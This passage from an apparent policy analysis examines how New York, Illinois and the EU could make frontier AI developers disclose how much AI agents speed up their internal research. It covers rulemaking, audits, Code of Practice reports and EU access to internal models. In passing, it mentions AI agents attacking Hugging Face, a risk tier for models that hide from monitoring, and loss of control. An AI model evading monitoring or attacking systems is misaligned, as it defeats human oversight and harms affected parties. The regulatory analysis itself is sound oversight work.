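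DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce this and other AI safety laws, which Cristy Phillips will lead. The unit will also help the office's other investigators and draft policy proposals. It will pursue violations of the law, but a company can comply fully with the RAISE Act without disclosing its research pace.

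DIGIT could do better on the recipient test because large developers must pay its operating costs, direct and indirect, in proportionate shares. Hiring 20 technical specialists at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $8 million a year, or $1 million per developer if eight registered and paid equally. The department already funds its supervision of banks and insurers by charging them. Whether DIGIT hires machine-learning researchers or more lawyers would then depend mainly on how it defines its job and how well it can compete with the salaries developers pay.

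According to the New York State Assembly's text of the amendment, a company's disclosure statement gives its names, addresses, owners and three contacts, one of whom must receive the office's inquiries, though this is not a duty to answer them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the ten sections of the article, and none concerns inspections, subpoenas or testing. The department might try to use its investigative powers over financial firms, but nobody has tested whether these extend to AI developers. New York's power to follow up on reports is therefore only slightly stronger than California's and much weaker than the Commerce Department's under section 705.

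### Whether DIGIT could write a rule on research automation

One provision of the RAISE Act might let the state ask for speedup data without new legislation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the article. Under the same section, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would promote safety and transparency, consistent with the article's "underlying purpose". The examples, which are expressly not exhaustive, are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending safety frameworks to the office.

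The case for a rule on research automation rests largely on the legislature's findings. In the Assembly's text, the legislature finds that mandatory and standardised disclosures are necessary to give the government "timely and accurate information", and that incident reporting helps it monitor the emergence of advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. Faster research makes such capabilities arrive sooner, so a regulator monitoring them has an interest in the pace of research. As in California, a safety framework must also cover internal use, and DIGIT could argue that it can't judge that part of the framework without knowing how much research the company's agents do.

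Lawyers for a developer would reply that the article is meant to prevent a few listed kinds of catastrophe, and that a productivity gain isn't one of them. The three examples all build on duties or documents that the article already creates, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples next to it. The history also favours the developers, because Hochul objected to broad obligations without enough specificity, and the legislature responded by adopting California's narrower text. A rule requiring companies to report their most commercially sensitive figures would be hard to reconcile with that compromise.

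The words "may consider" are also a problem because, read strictly, they let DIGIT think about new requirements but adopt only those that implement an existing provision. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would make most of the second sentence pointless. Morrison Foerster reads the section as a broad power to impose further reporting requirements, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says more cautiously that rules could "potentially" include such requirements.

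In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking restrictions that a public health council had written under a very general mandate. It did so partly because the council had acted without legislative guidance and because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. A developer would point out that lawmakers have introduced a separate bill to require reports on automated research, which suggests that they don't think the RAISE Act already does. One bill introduced in October is far from repeated failure, but the argument would be stronger if the bill died and DIGIT then adopted its contents by rule.

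The outcome would probably depend on how DIGIT wrote the rule. A modest version could define what a "summary" must contain. If a company has assessed the risks of its internal use, DIGIT could require the summary to include any estimate of the research speedup used in that assessment, with its range, and the share of computing power going to internal agents. This version would implement an existing duty, so it would need only the first part of section 1429. It would also have stopped a company from reporting only that its speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". The penalty provision helps because it applies when a large developer fails to send a "compliant document".

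The modest rule would not work for a company that had never assessed its speedup. To get monthly records of staffing, experiments and computing power from every developer, DIGIT would have to create a new report, which depends on the second part of section 1429. Because that section is broadly worded, it seems more likely than not that a court would accept some new report on internal use, but less likely that it would accept one as wide as an evaluator would want. It would be sensible for DIGIT to define the summary first and see what developers submit before creating a new report.

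### Sharing reports between states

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start this because its AI office belongs to a financial regulator and its law allows the reports to be forwarded. Narayan is concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased internal research model.

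The proposal would solve part of the recipient problem with little effort, because officials in other states could see a summary without each state passing its own reporting law. A channel built for confidential supervisory files should also be safer than email. At first, though, New York would send summaries to California and probably get none back. The receiving states would also need to promise confidentiality, since New York's exemption doesn't override their records laws.

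Even if forty state financial regulators have access to a summary, they may have no one who can judge a claim about algorithmic progress. The platform would help measure research speedups mainly if CAISI could log in, or if several states pooled their money to hire technical staff that none could afford alone.

### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that would require companies to report directly on research automation. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) says the reports would be quarterly and would cover how much of a company's AI research is automated, including whether its models are accelerating the development of later ones. Companies would also have 72 hours to report significant increases in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. Independent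 examiners licensed by the state would check the companies' safety practices and risk assessments, and DIGIT could limit the computing power used for training and automated research.

The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. This closes the gap left by the revenue threshold, which would miss a developer that spends heavily on computing but has no customers.

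The share of research that AI performs is useful to report, but it doesn't determine the speedup. Suppose two companies each report that AI does half of their research work. At one, AI does that half five times faster than people did, so Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.67. At the other, AI is only 1.2 times faster, and the overall speedup is about 1.09. An evaluator would need to know the time saved as well as the share, and would need computing records to check both.

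If a company's research pace doubles over a year at a steady rate, it rises by about 6% a month, and no three-day period contains an obvious jump that would prompt a 72-hour report. The 72-hour duty would work better when a new model suddenly takes over a stage of research. For gradual change, evaluators would have to rely on the quarterly reports, preferably with the same definitions each time.

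Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, considers the licensed examiners one of the bill's most important provisions. He told StateScoop that they need the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them". He also said that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were much better, but METR needed an invitation. A licensed examiner with a statutory role would not, although the strength of that role would depend on which records the examiner could insist on seeing.

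### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois's SB 315 was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, on the same day as New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

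An independent auditor could examine the basis for the company's summary, a check the two other states lack. How much the audit would reveal about research automation depends on what the auditor compares the company's conduct with.

Illinois auditors might check a company against its own safety framework. The New York State Senate's text of a bill from Gounardes defines a verifier as someone a developer engages to verify that it complies with its framework. If Illinois auditors worked like this, they would check only what the company had promised. An auditor could test whether OpenAI had followed its procedure for "AI self-improvement" if OpenAI included that category in its statutory framework. If Anthropic left its speedup threshold out of its Illinois framework, as it did in California, an auditor could confirm full compliance without looking at the threshold.

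The other possibility is to test whether the company's claims are accurate and complete. An auditor who checked only whether the public sentence on the speedup in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was true would have passed it. To judge whether the sentence gave a fair picture, the auditor would have needed the private version, as METR did, and might well have asked for a correction. This kind of audit would help a government evaluator, but it takes a lot of work. METR spent roughly 1,100 hours on one company and this one subject, while a safety framework that follows California's model covers ten topics.

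How much of the auditor's work reaches a government is just as important. Auditors of company accounts publish a short opinion, and the evidence stays in their working papers. If an auditor similarly concluded that an AI developer had followed its framework in all material respects, CAISI would learn almost nothing about research speed. The useful evidence would be the staffing figures, the division of computing power and the samples of agent logs in the auditor's working papers.

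Annual audits are also slow for tracking research speedups. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in about a year, so a yearly audit would give only one reading over such a period. An audit in 2028 could still reconstruct what happened earlier, but only if companies had kept usable internal records since 2026. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but those documents don't include most of what an auditor would want.

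Federal pressure may produce a supply of auditors before Illinois needs them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Firms hired now would have a year of experience by the time the Illinois audits start. They would also have been paid for a year by the companies they audit, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired has some reason to accept the client's definition of a speedup. State licensing, as in the proposed RAISE Act 2.0, would reduce that problem most if the state also assigned examiners to companies.

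Both laws might still face a federal challenge before they produce much evidence. Spangler notes that Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and in September a White House official was still complaining about a "patchwork" of state rules. Congress looks less hostile for now. Hashim and colleagues count three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

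## The EU Code of Practice: what a Model Report must contain

Unlike the state laws, the European Union's Code of Practice mentions research automation by name. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each of its most powerful models. The developer must describe in the report how the model is helping to build other models, but does not have to say how much faster the work is going.

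### How a voluntary code relates to a binding law

The binding duties are in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. They apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable in existence and could cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. They must assess risks from developing and using a model as well as from selling it.

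Article 55 doesn't explain how to meet these duties. The Code, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides one way. A developer can sign the Code and follow it, or show the Commission that it complies by other means. A developer that signs can withdraw at any time, but must still comply with Article 55.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply, but Article 55 reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards, the formal European technical standards that should eventually replace the Code. The Commission could therefore accept that a signatory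 had fully followed the Code and still find that it had failed to assess a risk that the law covers. For example, a thin answer about research automation might satisfy the Code but not Article 55.

Signing the Code simplifies a developer's dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code. Other developers must report what they do instead, for instance in a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's, and may get more requests for information and model access. The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

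### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories are small companies that this chapter will hardly affect, because it covers only models with systemic risk.

Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the Code. It announced its refusal before the first signatures came in, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

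This is fairly good news for evaluating research speedups, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies whose thresholds for research automation are described above, have all signed the Code. If Meta or DeepSeek sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, its gap analysis should in principle explain what it does in place of each measure, including those on AI-assisted development. But the AI Office would have to notice any omission.

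### The passages that reach research automation

Six passages in the chapter are relevant to research automation. Some concern the Model Report and others the safety framework, which signatories must also give the AI Office unredacted.

| Passage | What the signatory must do | Connection with AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1 | Consider a list of capabilities as possible sources of risk | The list includes automating AI research and development |
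| Appendix 1.4 | Assess four named risks for every model | One is loss of control, which may come from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models" |
| Measure 1.1(2)(c) | Estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far | Faster research should bring the date forward |
| Measure 7.1(2) | Describe how the model has been used and will be used | This includes its use in developing other models |
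| Measure 7.3(4) | Give a high-level description of plans for the model over the next six months | This includes the use of other AI to develop it |
| Measure 7.5 | Report material changes to the systemic risk landscape | Examples include new scaling laws, which relate inputs such as computing power to performance |

Appendix 1.4 is the biggest difference between the Code and the state laws. In California and New York, a company can decide that research automation isn't a catastrophic risk and leave it out. Under the Code, every signatory must assess loss of control, along with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each of the four, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached.

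Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If AI doubled the pace of a company's work while its staff stayed firmly in charge, the company could assess that risk thoroughly, find it low, and never estimate the speedup. The Code treats research automation as a possible cause of a disaster and does not require companies to measure a speedup for its own sake.

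OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* illustrates the difference. It is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps under the Code. Its tiers for loss of control rise from a model that can reliably complete multi-step tasks to one that outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. None of the tiers refers to the pace of OpenAI's research. The company's separate Preparedness Framework, which is its own policy, does include such a level, set at five times the 2024 pace. The AI Office could reasonably ask how anyone would measure the top tier's "superior to the most expert humans", although the full framework may be more precise than the public summary.

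A signatory could also treat a speedup as a separate systemic risk, though nothing obliges it to. The Code requires signatories to look beyond the four named risks, and its examples include risks from concentration of power. If one developer's research ran twice as fast as everyone else's, that could plausibly lead to concentrated power.

The safety margin is a better argument for requiring a speedup estimate. When a signatory decides that a model's risks are acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires it to leave a margin for error that accounts for how capabilities may improve after the assessment, and the Model Report must give details of that margin. Suppose a company leaves enough room for six months of progress at its old pace. If progress then runs at 1.9 times that pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, the margin lasts a little over three months. It's hard to see how a company could set the margin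 properly without some idea of how fast its research is moving, so the AI Office has a good reason to ask what pace the company assumed.

#### Use in developing other models

Measure 7.1(2), the most direct of the six passages, requires the Model Report to cover the model's past and expected uses, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a signatory must cover, and "use" means use by the signatory or anyone else. So a company can't leave out its own researchers' use of the model.

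The "and/or" is unfortunate because a company might claim to have met the requirement by describing only the model's role in evaluation. That argument would be weak, since the Code also calls for interpreting its measures in light of their purpose. But even an honest and complete description of how researchers use a model may not show how much of the work it does or how much time it saves.

#### Plans and changes in the landscape

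Measure 7.3(4) requires the company to describe the techniques and assets it intends to use over the next six months, how later and more advanced models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans. This is useful because Anthropic eventually declared its own threshold met on the basis of expected models. An evaluator could compare the plans in one report with the results described in the next. If a company repeatedly finished six months of planned work in four, that would be evidence of faster research, but only if the plans were specific enough to check.

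Measure 7.5 covers anything about a model's development, release or use that materially changes the systemic risk landscape, as far as this matters for managing those risks. A model that doubled its developer's research pace would seem to clearly qualify. But the Code's examples are all technical: new scaling laws, more efficient architectures, reasoning that people find harder to read, and better ways to train a model across several sites. A company could report a new architecture in detail without mentioning that AI agents had designed it.

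#### Estimated dates for the next risk tier

The estimates under Measure 1.1(2)(c) could give evaluators a rough indication of how fast a signatory expects its models to advance. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. METR (2025) includes a section for these estimates in a sample framework written to match the Code.

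Suppose a company estimates in January 2027 that its next loss-of-control tier is 24 months away. If nothing changes, its estimate in January 2028 should be 12 months. If it is 6 months instead, the company expects to do the remaining work in half the planned time, and an AI Office analyst who saw both estimates would have reason to ask why.

The estimate could also have changed because the original estimate was poor, because the company bought more computing power, or because it redefined the tier. Companies may base their estimates partly on joint forecasts with other developers, which would make differences between companies harder to see. OpenAI's public summary contains no dates. So these estimates can only serve as a warning sign.

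### The evidence that comes with the report

The Code requires much more detail about model tests than about research practice. A Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring, and how the company drew out the model's full abilities. The company must compare the model's scores with human scores where these exist. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more if the AI Office asks.

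If a company tests whether a model can carry out a research project, these samples let the AI Office read some complete attempts and see whether the model had good ideas or just tried everything. Anthropic published success rates for Claude's coding sessions without comparable samples. Still, test results are the least direct evidence of a speedup.

One evaluation method on the Code's list, the "human uplift study", comes closer. It measures how much better people perform with a model's help. These studies usually concern misuse, such as whether a novice gets further towards a biological weapon, but a trial of how much faster a company's researchers work with AI has the same design. If a company ran such a trial as part of its loss-of-control assessment, it would probably have to include the results in the Model Report, though it would have nothing to report if it had not run one.

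Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable after searching. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, to the extent that confidentiality agreements allow. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, twice what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the AI Office, covers who counts as qualified and independent.

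The Code's requirement covers evaluations of a model, so METR's test of Opus 5.5 is the kind of evaluation that belongs in a Model Report. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research pace probably isn't, because METR was measuring the company. The Model Report could therefore omit the external evidence that would most help evaluators judge research speedups.

Measure 7.7 allows redactions in a Model Report only where national security laws require them. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers, but this would not justify withholding the same passages from a Model Report. Other developers wouldn't see them anyway, because the Act's confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives, and the summary that signatories may have to publish can leave out sensitive commercial information.

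This is an advantage over METR's arrangement, but it protects only what a company has written in the report. If a company leaves out its estimate of the research speedup, the omission does not count as a redaction.

### When the report arrives

A Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the European market. The company may deliver it up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead and any changes to the risk landscape. It would therefore include a speedup reported under Measure 7.5, while a description of the model's use in research could come three weeks later. This delay matters little compared with the months during which researchers may already have been using the model.

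The Code is also weaker on the coverage test because it ties the report to the market. A model that a company uses only internally gets no Model Report of its own, though the Act's wider powers may partly fill this gap. Such a model might still appear in another model's report, because the six-month plans must cover the use of other AI models in development. But the company could refer to it as "other models" without naming it or describing its abilities.

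After release, a signatory must provide an updated report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. The update must again cover the model's uses and the six-month plans. California's default interval is three months, but the EU reports are likely to be far more substantial. Leading companies also release models often, so the AI Office might get new reports from such a company every few months. For example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and published a system card for Mythos 5.2 in November.

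A company can skip the required six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (the tools and resources it has access to) haven't changed. The second exception could let a research speedup go unreported. Suppose a company releases a model in January and by July has ten times as many copies of it working on research. The company could say that no update is due because the model is the same. The AI Office might reply that the extra computing power is a new affordance, since the Code lists computing power among the things a model can have access to.

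OpenAI's reading is looser than the Code's text. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI says it will "determine whether to update" its reports every six months. OpenAI also makes an exception if capabilities have not *materially* changed, a word that the Code's exception doesn't contain, and it leaves out tendencies and affordances. The differences may be careless drafting, but if OpenAI followed its own version, it could skip an update that the Code requires.

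A signatory must also update a report between scheduled dates if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model and the occurrence of a condition that the company itself listed as invalidating its case. Under the existing Code, a company could already voluntarily list "our research pace doubles" as one of those conditions, and it would then have to update the report if that happened.

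### A sample answer with no measured speedup

Suppose a large developer has to complete the two passages that bear most directly on research automation. For Measure 7.1(2), it could write:

> Employees use the model for coding, data analysis and writing. Our researchers also use it to develop future models. It writes and reviews code, runs experiments and helps interpret the results. It also helps test and monitor other models. We expect these uses to grow.

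For Measure 7.3(4), it could write:

> Over the next six months we plan to do more reinforcement learning, improve our training data and give agents longer tasks. Other models will generate some of the data, grade outputs and do engineering work. We expect later versions to be better at software and research, and we will extend our current monitoring to them.

These invented but plausible answers cover every item the two measures require. They would be equally true whether AI sped up the company's research by 10% or fivefold, and whether internal agents used 2% of its research computing power or 60%. If the developer's research pace doubled over the next six months, it could send the same text again and every sentence would still be accurate.

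To assess whether the AI Office would have to accept the sample answers, we can try the ordinary methods of interpreting EU law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses these methods to interpret a different part of the Code. It considers the wording, the surrounding text and the purpose, along with principles such as *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a provision practical effect.

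The wording favours developers that want to disclose little. Measure 7.3(4) calls only for a "high-level description" and Measure 7.1(2) for "a description", whereas the drafters explicitly asked for a "detailed" justification for accepting a model's risks. Under the Code, the level of detail should also be proportionate to the risk, so a company that rates its loss-of-control risk as low has an excuse to be brief.

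The Code's purpose favours the AI Office. The Code exists so that the Office can judge whether companies are managing systemic risk, and a description that fits every possible level of automation doesn't help with that. On this reading, the Office could insist that the company say roughly how much of its research the model does and how this has changed. It would be harder to argue that the Code requires a numerical speedup, since it never mentions the work needed to measure one.

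An answer that an evaluator could use need not be much longer:

> In the past month, internal agents used 22% of our research computing power, up from 6% six months earlier. Research staff grew by 10%. We estimate that AI makes our research 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as in early 2024, and we attach the method.

These figures are also invented. An evaluator could use them to check whether the agents' growing share of computing power fits the estimated speedup, and could ask the company about the baseline. The Code permits this answer but does not require it, so the Code only half passes the content test.

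### What the AI Office could ask for under Measure 10.1

Measure 10.1 lets the AI Office request records beyond the Model Report. Signatories must keep up-to-date, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger AI systems, the evaluations, and the safety mitigations. They must keep these for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment, although they need not gather these in one place until the Office asks.

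Faced with the sample answers, the AI Office could make at least three useful requests:

1. A detailed description of the agent systems that researchers use, including their software components. This would show what the agents can do unaided and where people step in, though not how many agents are running.
2. Full details of any evaluation of research ability, including human uplift studies.
3. The records behind the decision that the model had not reached the next risk tier.

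The third request could have revealed the most in Anthropic's case, because the company's private estimate of its speedup in August was much more informative than its public statement. If Anthropic had used that estimate in its risk assessment under the Code, the analysis behind it would be part of a key decision, and the AI Office could ask for it. But Anthropic could argue that the AI Office was not entitled to the records if it had treated its speedup threshold as a voluntary policy outside the Code, as it does under SB 53.

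The list doesn't include staffing figures or the division of computing power. Measure 8.2 of the Code mentions staff, money and computing power, but only to ensure that the people responsible for managing risk get enough of them. The AI Office could request records of staffing and computing power if the company had relied on them in a key decision. Otherwise it would have to use its legal powers under the Act, which don't depend on the Code.

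### Whether the AI Office can use the answers

The Code does best on the recipient test. The AI Office both receives the reports and has technical staff to evaluate models, so one agency doesn't have to forward them to another. The Office is also already following automated AI research. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, this was one of three topics in a review of technological developments that the Office presented to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, which might give the Office's staff a closer view of how companies work.

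Expert readers still depend on what companies choose to define and count. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office is enforcing rules using definitions that are partly the developers' own and hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show companies' choices without dictating them. For research speedups, the choices would include the baseline period, whether "faster" refers to staff or to overall progress, and how the company separates the effect of AI from that of extra computing power. The taxonomy would make companies' figures much easier to compare, but it would not show whether they were right.

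Verification is a separate weakness. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others tell EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims, including those about computing use. The Code gives the AI Office a lot to read and several grounds for asking follow-up questions, but developers that sign the Code keep their records on their own computers.

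The AI Office could get better answers from companies without new legislation. It can issue guidance on the Code's concepts, and the Code must be interpreted in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. Guidance on Measure 7.1(2) could specify that a description of a model's use in research should include the agents' share of research computing power and any speedup estimate the company already has. The Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which exists to make companies apply the Code consistently, and could negotiate common definitions there.

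Changing the Code itself would be slower. The Office has promised to review it at least every two years, so a review is due by mid-2027. It would then invite signatories to sign the new version, and a company that didn't want to report its speedup could decline to sign.

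## The EU AI Office's powers and unreleased models

If a Model Report is too vague to show a research speedup, the AI Office can ask for more information. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the Commission, acting through the Office, demand records from developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. These powers also cover developers that never signed the Code. Lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is where a speedup would appear first.

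### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any additional information it needs to judge whether they comply. Unlike the Code's Measure 10.1, Article 91 isn't limited to a list, so the Office could ask for staffing figures and how developers divide their computing power. The Office must connect its request to a legal duty. For research speed it could rely on the Article 55 duty to assess systemic risks, because Recital 110 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) includes models training other models among those risks.

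The Office could use Article 91 to ask Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment if it can explain why the document bears on Anthropic's compliance. Article 91 applies to the model's developer, so the Office could not use it to ask METR.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information, even if the company was only negligent. If the Office had asked Anthropic in August for its best estimate of its research speedup, answering "Not yet by a factor of 2" would have risked a fine, given the company's private estimate.

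Enforcement may be slow. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a first request gets a second, and risks a fine only after that.

Article 92 lets the Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can do this if a company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it. The company must provide access through an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model) or by other means, which can include source code. The Office sets the deadline for access and writes its own findings, so it would have more control over its tests than METR had over its test of Opus 5.5.

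Article 91 is the more useful power for measuring a speedup because model tests are weak evidence of one. The Office could still use an evaluation to check a company's evidence, for instance by giving the model some of the open-ended coding tasks on which Anthropic reports a 76% success rate and scoring the results itself.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or make the company withdraw the model. Withdrawal has no effect on a model that was never on sale, so only the requirement to reduce the risk would matter for an internal model.

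None of these articles lets the Office search a company's premises or question its staff, powers that section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the US government. The Office would have to work mostly from written answers, checking them against each other and against its own tests.

### Whether the Act covers models that stay inside a company

Companies often use their best models for some time before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a METR estimate that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Unless internal use itself counts as placing a model on the European market, no Model Report is due before release, or at all if the company never releases the model.

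The AI Act's wording gives companies a good argument that it doesn't cover models they use only internally. Article 2 distinguishes between an AI model, which is the trained network, and an AI system, which adds the software, tools and permissions people need to use it. The Act covers companies that place either on the market. It also covers companies that put a system into service, including for their own use, but has no matching wording for models. A company can argue that the legislature left internal models out on purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

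Recital 97 is the most important text on this question, and parts of it support each side. One part favours coverage by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive route to covering internal models. To automate research, a model needs access to the company's code, its computing cluster and tools for running experiments, and a model with all of those is an AI system. On this reading, the Act would apply from the day a company gives its researchers a working agent.

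But the same recital says that the obligations do not apply to a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow the recital. Their list of ways to place a model on the market, as reproduced by the law firm Freshfields, includes cloud services, mobile apps and use for internal processes. The Commission adds in its FAQ that internal processes count only if they are essential to a product or service for others, or affect the rights of people in the EU.

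The question is then whether AI agents that do a company's research are essential to what it sells. A company could argue that customers could still use its existing models if every research agent stopped, and that its staff built earlier models without agents. The AI Office could reply that the company's product is a series of new models, which it can no longer produce on schedule without the agents. Anthropic has said that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, which supports the Office's argument.

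The Office's argument gets stronger as the speedup grows. If agents make researchers 1.2 times as productive, losing them would cut output by about a sixth, and the company could probably manage without them. If they make researchers 4 times as productive, losing them would cut output by three quarters. The case for coverage is therefore strongest for the companies with the largest speedups, but the Office may need the speedup figure to prove that it was entitled to request that figure.

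Pistillo also tests a broader argument, that "placing on the market" could include any use in the course of business, even the developer's own. The Commission's guide to product rules defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and an EU law on deforestation explicitly includes use in a trader's own business. This reading would cover nearly every internal model, but it would also remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, as Pistillo acknowledges. A court would want to know why the legislature used two terms. A better argument is that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's narrow internal software but not its most powerful model.

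The guidelines don't bind the courts, and a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter definitively.

The Act's reach also depends on location, through phrases such as the "Union market" and use "in the Union". Nobody knows how courts will apply these phrases to an engineer in Paris who uses an agent running in Texas. The Act also covers AI systems used outside the EU by companies based there if the output is used in the EU, which might include research results sent to European staff. A company could avoid the Act by keeping both the agents and their results away from its EU offices, much as a developer could avoid New York's law.

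### The exemptions for research

Two further provisions exempt research, and companies could try to use either of them for AI agents that help to build new models.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general model that also writes emails and will later be sold doesn't qualify. A model trained specially to do AI research might qualify, if that research is "scientific". Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and Pistillo bases the distinction on the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production.

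By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, and using agents to get more work out of the company's chips would be product-oriented. The analogy is limited because AI has no equivalent of a tonne, and because the particle physics experiments at CERN are both scientific and enormous. Scientific research is also a much broader category under EU privacy law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company would probably cite that law instead. Even so, a company whose agents spend most of their time building its next commercial model would struggle to show that science was their sole purpose.

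Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Suppose a company uses agents based on Model A to develop Model B. The work on Model B is exempt, and the company might claim that Model A's part in that work is too. Pistillo reads the exemption as covering a model only until its own deployment, internal or external. On this reading, the use of Model A is not exempt, because Model A is already in service. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could keep a model outside the law indefinitely by having it work on successors.

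### What applies before release

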